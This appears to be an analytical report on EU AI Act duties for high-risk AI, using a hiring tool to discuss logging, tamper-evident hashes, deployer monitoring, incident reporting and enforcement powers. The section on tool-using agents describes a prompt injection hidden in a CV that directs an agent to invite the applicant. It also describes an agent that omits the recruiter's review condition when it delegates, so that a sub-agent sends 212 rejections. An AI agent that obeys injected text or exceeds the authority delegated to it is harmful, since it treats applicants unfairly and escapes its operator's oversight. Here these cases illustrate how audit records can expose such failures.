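| Did a person review the result? | No answer | Someone opened the application for nine seconds |
| Did the score decide the outcome? | No answer | Probably, since it was below the threshold and nobody overrode it |
| Does the tool mark down people with career breaks? | No answer | Only with the entries and answers of many other applicants |

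A single nine-second review proves little, but if nine seconds is typical of four hundred reviews, the recruiter is probably just confirming what the tool proposes. The fuller entry also shows that the applicant missed an interview by four points. If the software company's tests show that scores are often off by that much, as in the better instructions for use described earlier, the scores are not accurate enough for the cutoff the employer is using.

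It is harder to determine whether the minimal entry is lawful. The software company could log its updates separately, calculate monthly statistics before discarding the scores, and claim that it had served each purpose in Article 12. An authority could fairly object that the company could not investigate a suspected fault without individual scores. Until a standard or a court settles the matter, a cautious company would log the fuller version.

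### When a log cannot support a legal finding

A log can satisfy Article 12 and still leave a legal question unanswered. Janssen's July 2026 technical report, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for this. A record is sufficient to answer a yes-or-no question only if some procedure can correctly derive the answer from the record's content in every case the question covers. The record is insufficient if two different courses of events could leave the same record but require different answers.

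Janssen derives a two-part criterion from this. The record must type its events, meaning it must connect them to the legal category at issue, such as "protected data". It must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was valid at the time. The criterion applies only to findings about particular events. Janssen excludes fairness, non-discrimination and robustness, which concern how a system behaves over many cases.

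The report applies the criterion to four questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a human could have intervened, whether an information barrier held, and whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it. Janssen argues that a log recording only actions, times and permissions omits information needed to answer each one.

Even the fuller entry for application 48213 does not show whether the recruiter, R-07, could have intervened to stop the rejection. It records that she looked at the application and overrode nothing, but not whether her account allowed her to override a score or whether the tool had already emailed the rejection at 11:00. The software company would have to add her permissions at that moment and the time of the email.

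The argument's core logic is sound but nearly tautological. Janssen defines a bare log as one without the typing and relations, then shows that it cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. How much this matters depends on whether real logs lack them, and the report has no data on that. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if real logs already include them. In a register of claims graded from A to E, the claim that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 but fail to support the human oversight required by Article 14 gets a C, as a defensible but contestable inference.

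Janssen has designed, but not yet run, an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions. One panel would use only an action log, one a log that also records the origins of information, and one a record with both the relations and the legal typing. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. But the researcher decides what each record contains, so a positive result would not show what companies' logs contain.

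The criterion is also stricter than legal practice. Auditors and courts rarely rely on the log alone. They may find the recruiter's permissions in the employer's personnel system and the time of the rejection in the applicant's inbox. Courts also make findings when the evidence leaves some doubt. The argument is convincing as advice on what to log, because evidence kept elsewhere may be gone or hard to match by the time of an audit. But it does not establish that a company with a sparser log has broken the Act, and Janssen does not claim this.

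### AI agents that call tools and delegate tasks

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, such as databases or email services, and sometimes by handing parts of the task to other agents. Suppose the recruiter asks an agent to rank the applicants and draft replies for her to check. The agent hands the drafting to a second agent but does not pass on the condition that she must check the replies. The second agent sends 212 rejections. An auditor finds 212 messages in the email service's log, sent from an account with permission to send them. The entries are accurate, but they do not record whether the recruiter authorised the rejections.

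To find out, the auditor has to trace the chain of authority from the email back to the recruiter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides such a chain into five levels: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tools. At each handover, the log would need to record who passed on authority, for what task, within what limits and for how long. The auditor could then see that the recruiter included her condition in her request to the main agent, but that the main agent omitted it from its request to the second agent.

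The review distinguishes this chain of delegation from provenance, the record of where information came from. In a prompt injection, for example, an applicant might hide a sentence in her CV telling the agent to invite her to an interview. The delegation records would look normal, since the agent had permission to send invitations. Only the provenance could show that the instruction came from a CV rather than from the recruiter.

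Janssen gives a similar example of an information barrier, in which one agent in a firm reads confidential files on a deal and another sends messages to the trading desk. The firm permits both actions, but it has broken the rules if information from the files reached the traders, and the two separate log entries cannot show whether it did. Better logging helps only where the system can record how the information moved. An agent that summarises a file may lose track of where each fact came from, and a log will miss information that an employee carries from one screen to another.

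Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, chosen from about 180, and concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and leave it open to challenge. Because they reviewed publications rather than companies' logs, they may have missed undescribed systems, including some good ones and many bad ones. Article 12 has no separate rules for agents, so an authority that wanted a hiring agent's chain of delegation would have to argue that "appropriate" traceability includes it.

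### What chained hashes can reveal

An employer facing a complaint might be tempted to edit its log. Chained cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different string, and finding two inputs with the same string is practically impossible. In a chained log, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

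hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose the tool gave applicant 48213 a score of 66, and the employer later changes it to 61 so that it falls below the threshold. When an auditor recalculates the hash for that entry, it no longer matches the stored one. If the employer replaces the stored hash too, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and each further replacement causes the same mismatch in the following entry, up to the end of the log.

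An employer that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a consistent forgery. It could also delete the most recent entries without breaking the chain. The method works only if someone else, such as the software company or a timestamping service, regularly receives a copy of the latest hash. The auditor can then detect any change to the entries that hash covers, but cannot recover the original score.

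A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the tool made it. If a fault made the tool log 61 when it had shown the recruiter 66, the chain would preserve the wrong number. If the tool never logged an application, the chain would still be unbroken. To check completeness, an auditor needs an independent count, such as the number of applications that arrived in the employer's inbox. Janssen likewise distinguishes a record's integrity from its truth and from whether it can be used to answer a legal question.

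Articles 12 and 19 do not require chained hashes or any other protection against edits. ISO/IEC's draft requires organisations to identify what they need to do to protect the integrity of their logs, but does not prescribe chained hashes.

### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

An applicant's score is personal data, and so is the record that recruiter R-07 spent nine seconds on an application. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, organisations may keep data that identifies people only for as long as required by the purposes for which they process it. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR, and its retention rules in Articles 19 and 26(6) contain an express exception where data protection law provides otherwise.

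The GDPR is a weak basis for deleting logs after a few weeks. It sets no general number of months for keeping personal data, and it allows organisations to process such data when a legal obligation requires it. The six-month minimum is such an obligation, so keeping necessary log data for that long should normally be lawful. Keeping logs for more than six months is harder, because the employer has to justify the longer period itself. A deadline for discrimination claims would be a good reason, but the possibility that a researcher might one day want to study the tool would not. The European draft's rule on irreversible harm could require an even longer period, but following a standard under the AI Act would not excuse a breach of the GDPR.

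The employer can reduce the conflict by keeping different data for different periods. The log can hold a reference to the applicant's answers instead of a copy, so that the employer can delete the answers separately. Once the time for claims has passed, the employer can remove the application number and keep the score, version and threshold for statistics, as long as nobody can link them to a person. According to VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, the international standard permits access by third parties, such as outside auditors, only if they can guarantee that they will store the data securely and delete them once they are no longer needed.

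Deleting personal data can also break a chain of hashes. One solution is to store the data outside the log and put only their hash in the chained entry, so the employer can later delete the data without breaking the chain. But a score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The system should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing, and the employer must delete that value along with the data.

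Bias tests need data that a log would not normally contain, such as applicants' ethnic origin, and an employer should not add such data to every entry. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union opened the Article 4a exception for such data to deployers as well as providers. An employer could use the exception to collect the data for a particular test, but it would have to do so while it can still link each score to an applicant.

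## What deployers must do and how monitoring leads to changes

Logs and instructions help correct a hiring tool only if someone acts on them, and the AI Act divides this work between the two companies. Under Article 26, the employer must supervise the tool and report problems. Under Articles 20, 72 and 73, the software company must look for problems, investigate them and fix the tool. For hiring tools, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 should in practice also begin in December 2027. The two articles have formally applied since August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, but those parts include the rules that define high-risk systems.

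### The employer's duties under Article 26

The employer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions for use. If the instructions tell employers not to reject anyone on the score alone, the employer needs a procedure in which a recruiter reads each application before rejecting it. The software company therefore defines part of the employer's legal duties when it writes the instructions, and vague instructions leave it unclear what the employer must do.

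The employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the software company to design the tool so that the recruiter can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override a score and stop it. The design must also help her remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An employer could train her and still make oversight impossible by giving her too much work. Reviewing four hundred applications takes one hour at nine seconds each and twenty hours at three minutes each. "Support" should include enough time for careful review, but Article 26 sets no minimum and leaves employers free to organise their own staff.

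The employer must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It does not control what applicants write, but it chooses the application form and any software that prepares the answers. If it transcribes telephone applications with a program that garbles speech in regional accents, it must fix the problem itself.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the workers who will be subject to it and their representatives. This adds little for a tool that scores outside applicants, but it applies when employees compete for an internal post. A separate rule covers applicants. A deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using the system. The notice need not contain a score or any reasons. Under Recital 137 of the Act, compliance with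 transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that the use of a system is legal.

A city council that uses the tool must also register its use in the EU database, and it must not use the tool if the software company has failed to register it. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial services law already imposes on them.

### Who must assess the impact and who can demand an explanation

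Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this for nearly all Annex III systems. Any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do it. The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long. It also covers which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

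None of these duties apply to a hotel chain that uses the hiring tool, because they depend on the type of employer. They do apply to a city council that uses the same tool, although an unfair rejection may harm the applicant just as much in either case.

A deployer may rely on its own assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has made. This saves work, but the software company does not know who applies to the council or how many applications each recruiter handles. The European Union's Digital Omnibus also allowed deployers to reuse relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

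The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not depend on the type of employer. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer if three conditions hold:

- The deployer took a decision about her on the basis of an Annex III system's output.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

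A rejected applicant can qualify for an explanation even if a recruiter confirmed the rejection, because the decision need not be fully automated. The employer must clearly explain the AI tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

For application 48213, the employer could answer that the tool gave the applicant a score of 61, that applicants need at least 65 to be invited, and that a recruiter opened the application and left the score unchanged. It is less clear whether she can learn why she scored 61. The reason seems to be a main element of a decision that depended on the score, but if the tool cannot produce reasons for its scores, the employer may be unable to give one. An employer that has already deleted the log may not even have the score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, as the GDPR does for some fully automated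 decisions.

| Deployer and system | Impact assessment (Article 27) | Explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain, hiring tool | No | Yes |
| City council, the same hiring tool | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, credit scoring | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital, AI in a surgical robot | No | No |
| Electricity grid operator, AI safety component | No | No |

The surgical robot falls outside both articles because product law, not Annex III, makes it high-risk. The grid operator's system is in Annex III, but both articles expressly exclude critical infrastructure.

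### What the exemptions leave for critical infrastructure

The exclusion makes sense for much of this equipment. A system that detects dangerous pressure in a gas pipe makes no decisions about particular people, so the operator would owe nobody an explanation. The exclusion makes less sense when a system determines who bears a loss. Suppose an operator uses AI to keep the electricity grid from collapsing, and the system cuts off some districts during shortages. If it repeatedly cuts off the same district, a resident who depends on an electric ventilator cannot demand an explanation under Article 86. Article 27 also does not require the operator, even if publicly owned, to assess beforehand whom the cuts would affect.

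All the general duties in Article 26 still apply, and the operator must suspend use of the system if it may present a risk. The provider's own risk management must cover fundamental rights as well as safety. Residents and anyone else with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

The provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, which is a stricter rule than for most other systems. A blackout that ends after six hours may not count as irreversible, but the provider would still have to report it if it seriously harmed someone's health. An auditor later checking whether the power cuts were fair may find good technical records but no document in which the operator considered whom they would affect.

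### When an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), an employer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or gives another system a high-risk purpose, such as by turning an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, examines the case of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer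 has added another use listed in Annex III and data the model had not been trained or tested on.

Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, or use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cutoff for the shortlist. Neither change alters the code or training data. Schnurr leaves these cases open and asks for official guidance. The answer should probably depend on what the vendor assessed. If the vendor tested the full range of settings, it has already foreseen an employer changing them. But using the tool to choose a finance director looks like a new purpose if the vendor tested it only on applications from shop assistants.

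Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require an employer that modifies a system to notify the original provider. An employer could therefore become a provider without realising it, while the original provider continues to treat the employer's complaints as reports of faults in the original system.

### From a drop in interviews to a corrected tool

Suppose the employer compares interview rates by age every quarter. In the first quarter of 2028, it interviewed 30 of 150 applicants over fifty. In the second quarter, it interviewed 15 of 150, while the rate for younger applicants stayed at 20%. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference that large only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons.

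The AI Act does not clearly require the employer to make this comparison. Article 26 requires monitoring based on the instructions for use, so if the instructions do not mention age, the employer might check only that the tool is running properly. Article 4a allows deployers to use sensitive data to detect bias but expressly does not require them to look for it. The employer's main reason to check for bias is equality law.

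The employer must suspend use of the tool once it has reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to fundamental rights. It must also inform the authority and either the software company or the distributor without undue delay. A halved interview rate should be reason enough, since the employer does not need proof. However, the employer has incentives not to suspend or report. Suspension means reading hundreds of applications without the tool, and a report to the authority draws attention to rejections for which the employer itself may be liable.

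When the software company learns of the risk, Article 20 requires it to investigate the causes immediately, together with the employer, and to inform the authority. Each has evidence that the other lacks, since the employer knows whom it interviewed and the software company knows that it installed version 4.3 for all its customers on 1 April. They might find that the employer raised its cutoff that month and should reconsider it. Or they might find that version 4.3 no longer recognises the names of vocational qualifications that schools stopped awarding in the 1990s, so many older applicants lose several points.

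If the fault puts the tool in breach of the Act, the software company must make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. For example, the company might restore the previous version within a day, then repair and retest the new one. It must also inform the other employers that use the tool, so one employer's check can protect people applying to employers that never compared interview rates.

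The company must then update its records. Risk management under the Act is a continuing process that uses monitoring data, so the company should record the risk that the tool misreads old qualifications. It also needs to add the change and the new test results to the technical documentation, and any remaining limitation to the instructions. An auditor in 2030 could check whether the company repeated the test at each later update. However, these articles do not require anyone to rescore or notify the older applicants who missed out on an interview in the spring.

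#### Reporting a serious incident

The company must also decide whether the fault is a serious incident. The definition in Osborne Clarke's comparison covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Those obligations should include the ban on age discrimination in employment.

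Under Article 73, the company must report a serious incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the company, or where applicable the employer, becomes aware of the incident. This drops to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The company may send an incomplete report first. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the software company, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

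Fifteen days is a short time to decide a legal question that may take a court years. A neutral rule that disadvantages older people can be lawful if the employer can justify it, and the software company may not know the employer's reasons. A company reluctant to report could argue that there is no infringement until a court finds one. That reading would make the reporting duty almost useless in discrimination cases, because the judgment would come long after the fault.

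Under Article 73, the company must also inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore save a working copy of version 4.3 before it begins the repair.

#### What the software company must monitor itself

Article 72 requires the company to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout the tool's lifetime, following a plan in the technical documentation. The company should not wait for an employer to complain. But it may see scores without knowing who got an interview. Employers only have to share information "where relevant", so the company would need a contract to receive interview results regularly.

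The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The legislators wanted to let companies tailor monitoring to their own organisation, but auditors may find it harder to compare one company's monitoring with another's.

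Monitoring one system can also miss a fault caused by its interaction with another. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system's developers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the alarm system's provider may not know about the update.

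### Which changes require a new assessment

A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either alters the system's intended purpose or affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

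Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A tool that learns only when the company retrains it every quarter may not count as continuing to learn in use. This should rarely matter, since the general definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

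| | Scheduled retraining | Switch of the underlying language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The tool's parameters, after training on the last twelve months of applications | The model that reads and grades the answers |
| Planned in advance? | Yes, with the data, method, tests and acceptable results | Perhaps only as a general possibility |
| Likely effect | Small, if the results stay within the plan | Accuracy, bias and explanations may all change |
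| New assessment? | No, unless the change goes beyond the plan and affects compliance | Probably, unless the plan covers the switch |

A useful retraining plan sets numerical thresholds. The company might specify that the new version must score within five points of recruiters' ratings for at least 78% of applicants overall and 70% of those writing in a second language. If a version reaches only 64% for second-language writers, the company should keep the old one. If it releases the new one anyway, it can no longer rely on the plan. Because recent hiring decisions reflect the tool's own scores, retraining on them may also teach the tool to repeat its mistakes. Article 15 requires developers to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in systems that continue to learn.

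Switching the model is harder to plan, because a new model may grade more accurately on average but less accurately for some groups. The company could state in advance that it will accept any model that passes a fixed set of tests. An authority might not accept this, since the change must be "pre-determined by the provider" and the replacement model may not exist yet. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition can spare them later assessments, but if it is also vague, an auditor has little to compare the changes against.

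A new assessment does not have to be a major obstacle for a hiring tool, because the software company carries it out itself. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules, which Schnurr discusses, also lets companies skip tests of anything a modification does not affect. Schnurr nevertheless warns that reading "substantial modification" too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends excluding routine updates. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would probably benefit from a narrow reading, though CERRE states that these companies are not responsible for its contents.

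Schnurr also suggests guarding against a narrow reading by periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. This seems worth the effort, because a tool whose scores drift by one point every quarter will be twelve points from the assessed version after three years.

The definition of substantial modification works badly for unplanned repairs. The company did not plan its repair of version 4.3, and the repair affects compliance by restoring it, so a literal reading would require a new assessment for removing a discriminatory fault. It would be more sensible to exclude repairs that only return the tool to the performance the company originally assessed. The AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

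### Older systems and the incentive to leave them alone

The rules on planned changes give companies considerable room to adapt systems that the Act covers. The incentives are different for high-risk systems marketed before the start date, because under amended Article 111(2) the Act generally applies to those who provide or use such a system only if its design changes significantly from that date on.

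According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, this exemption covers the whole type and model. If the software company lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can sell the tool to new customers in 2029 without technical documentation or a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Employers that use it would not have the duties in Article 26 either, and a rejected applicant presumably could not demand an explanation under Article 86.

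The company therefore has a reason to release its tool early and change it little. If it discovers that the old tool scores second-language writers unfairly and that only a different model would fix this, replacing the model could bring the tool under all the high-risk duties at once, while leaving it alone would not. It is also unclear how much the company may change the tool before those duties apply. A recital of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". But identifying a substantial modification depends on a comparison with the initial conformity assessment, which an old tool may never have had.

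There is no evidence yet of how companies will respond. The incentive is probably stronger for older scoring software that works well enough without updates than for tools built on language models, where developers retire old models and customers expect newer ones. Customers may also insist on a version that complies with the Act. Equality and data protection law apply to old tools in any case.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Legislators kept this date when they postponed the start of the obligations, so the transition period for a city council's hiring tool shrank from four years to two years and eight months. A software company that sells the same tool to councils and hotels may respond to the deadline by offering both a compliant version.

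There is a good case for some transition rule. Companies designed their existing tools before these requirements applied, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the reasons for design choices made years earlier. If every old system came under the Act on the same day, companies might withdraw tools that employers and schools rely on, and new authorities would have to supervise all the old systems at once. Applying the transition rule to a whole type and model also keeps identical copies sold a week apart under the same rules.

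These arguments support a long transition better than a permanent exemption, and the legislators set an end date for the public sector. They are also weak reasons to exempt old tools from monitoring and incident reporting, since a company can start both without reconstructing its old records. EU medical device law already applies its monitoring and incident-reporting rules to older devices during their transition period.

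## Who checks compliance and what they may inspect

The software company can put its hiring tool on sale without any outsider having examined it. Once the tool is in use, an authority can demand far more evidence, including the tool's training data, than the employer or a rejected applicant will see. But many member states have been slow to set up such an authority.

### The check before marketing

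The type of check depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Article 43*, together with the paragraph on products that the European Union rewrote in the Digital Omnibus, sets out how the checks are divided.

| System | Who checks it before it goes on the market |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider, through internal control |
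| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as surgical robots | Whoever the law on that product requires |

For the hiring tool, the company therefore needs only internal control. Annex VI describes the procedure, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company verifies that its quality management complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. Annex VI does not require the company to run new tests for these checks or to have them done by people who did not build the tool.

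Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need assessment by a notified body. Recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that these bodies' work under Annex III "currently concerns only biometric AI systems", so they do not have the wider role that Verma and colleagues describe. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU database also overstates their role by stating that every provider of a biometric system must submit a notified body's certificate. Under Article 43, a provider that has applied the harmonised standards can proceed without a notified body. This option makes little difference for now because there are no harmonised standards for the technical requirements. If there are still none in December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted its own specifications, every biometric provider will need an outside assessment. For systems intended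 for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing check. A notified body that examines a surgical robot under medical device law will also examine its AI. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add AI, if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Notified bodies for products may assess AI under their existing status if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

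### The dispute over self-assessment

Internal control creates a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether the hiring tool passes also loses sales if it fails. Much of the Act's wording is open to interpretation. For example, a system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent" and its level of traceability "appropriate", and the company can settle each doubt in its own favour. Even an honest company can miss problems, because engineers who did not think of career breaks when they designed the tool will probably not think of them when they assess it.

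Defenders of internal control can argue that an outside assessment would bring fees and delays, and that the provider would have to repeat it after every substantial modification. Existing certifiers mostly know about product safety, so a body that is good at testing lifts may be poor at finding age discrimination in a ranking of job applicants. The legislators gave this lack of experience as a reason to limit outside assessment, at least at first, in Recital 125 of the Act. An outside assessor is also not fully independent, because the provider chooses and pays the notified body. Under internal control, the provider must still sign a declaration that the system complies, and an authority can later hold it to account for that declaration.

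The argument from expertise is good for now but should weaken as assessors gain experience. Article 43 allows for this by letting the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems, taking into account how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Whether later supervision justifies self-assessment depends on how often authorities inspect. Without regular inspections, it is hard to tell careful assessments from careless ones, and a company that expects no inspection has little to fear from a weak assessment. Rare inspections would also distort the Commission's review, because they would find few faults and make internal control look more effective than it was. Self-assessment is defensible for hiring tools if authorities regularly examine a sample of them, including tools that nobody has complained about.

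### What market surveillance authorities may demand

Which authority supervises a system depends on what the system is used for. Financial supervisors normally cover banks' credit scoring, while data protection authorities, or others with similar independence, cover AI used in policing, migration and justice. The authority that already supervises a product usually supervises the AI in it too. The Act leaves member states to choose the authority for hiring tools.

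*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires the software company to answer a reasoned request with all the information and documentation needed to show that the tool complies. The company must also give access to any logs under its control. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* gives the authority "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them for its task. This access may be remote, for example through a programming interface.

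The authority must meet two further conditions to get access to source code. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. In the hiring case, the authority might first read the test reports, then use the tool to score pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. If it were still unsure whether the tool complied, it could ask for the code. The company might reply that the authority should try one more test, which could delay the investigation.

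The authority may learn little from the code if the tool is a neural network, because the scores then depend mostly on parameters learned in training, and the code reveals little about them. Article 74 does not mention parameters, so it is unclear whether they count as source code, documentation or neither.

The rules on deployers are less specific. Paragraph 12 names only providers, but paragraph 1 extends the general powers in the EU's market surveillance regulation to every operator under the Act, including deployers. Authorities can use those powers to require documents and data on compliance and to inspect premises without notice. Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities.

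| Evidence | From the software company | From the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and test reports | Yes, under Articles 21 and 74 | The employer usually has none |
| Training, validation and testing data | Yes, where necessary | The employer usually has none |
| Source code | Yes, under the two conditions | The employer usually has none |
| Logs | Those under its control, under Article 21 | Those under its control, through the general powers |
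| Cutoffs, interview results, recruiters' training and workload | The company usually has little of this | Yes, through the general powers, if relevant to compliance |

The authority needs both columns to investigate the halved interview rate for older applicants. It has a good argument that interview results by age are information about compliance with the AI Act, since employers must monitor the tool and act when it may endanger fundamental rights. But the employer could object that the results concern only equality law, and Article 74 would be clearer if it gave the authority the same express access to deployers' records.

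Another gap arises when the tool runs on another company's language model, because the software company cannot hand over training data it never had. Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

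### The AI Office's new powers

The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of some systems. The Office's powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the high-risk duties it will use them to enforce do not yet apply. The Office supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. It also supervises systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both the model and the system. The second category excludes AI related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

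A national authority supervises the hiring tool if the software company built it on another company's model. If the model's developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool, so investigating one rejection may require both. If the national authority has well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, it can ask the Office to act against the developer, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Some of the logs may be due for deletion after six months, so this wait could take up much of the time available to inspect them.

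Under Articles 75a to 75d, the Office may ask a company for information by simple request, which the company can decline, or require it by decision. Its officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the court may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

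The Office may also order a company to give access to its system and explain it, so the engineers behind a hiring tool would have to do more than hand over files. It may order the company to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance, which could prevent the routine deletion of logs. The Act gives national authorities no equally explicit power to order retention, so a national authority that receives a complaint five months after a rejection should request copies of the logs at once.

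The Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors. Unlike commercial auditors, they work for the Office and do not depend on the company for their fee. The Office can reclaim its supervision costs from a company only in connection with a breach. A small number of systems under the Commission's supervision need an outside assessment before sale. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

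A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching any provision that applies to it, with higher limits for prohibited practices. The limit for giving incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company resists an inspection or ignores an order.

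The Office must publish its decisions on breaches, with the company's name and any penalty. It may instead close a case by making the company's promises binding. It must publish that decision too, but applicants might learn only what the company agreed to change, not whether its tool had discriminated.

### How equality bodies obtain evidence

A rejected job applicant who suspects age discrimination may turn to her country's equality body. Under the original Article 77, that body could request the AI Act documentation directly from the software company or the employer. Since the Omnibus, it must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to provide access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from them "without undue delay".

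The change spares companies from answering several authorities separately, and it alerts the market surveillance authority to a possible fault. But it adds a step with no fixed deadline, and national law may give the applicant only a few months to sue. If the market surveillance authority considers a request too broad, the two bodies may have to argue over what the equality body needs. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to question the employer directly, which may be quicker in some countries.

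If the documents do not show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The authority must closely involve the equality body in that test. The test may be more useful than the documents, because an equality body may know discrimination law well but employ nobody who can test software.

### What the public can see

The public's main source of information will be an EU database. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, providers of most Annex III systems must register themselves and the system before it goes on the market. Public bodies must also register their use of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 131*, private deployers may register voluntarily. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher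 could download and compare all the entries on recruitment.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the contents of an entry. For the hiring tool, it will include:

- the provider's contact details, and the tool's trade name and status
- its intended purpose, with a short description of its input data and operating logic
- the countries in which it is available
- the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use

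The entry does not contain the technical documentation, the full test reports or any logs. The applicant can read the instructions only if she can find the entry. The employer must tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system, but the Act does not expressly require the notice to name the product. She cannot search for the hotel chain that rejected her unless the chain has registered voluntarily. If she had applied to a city council instead, she could find its entry and read a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment.

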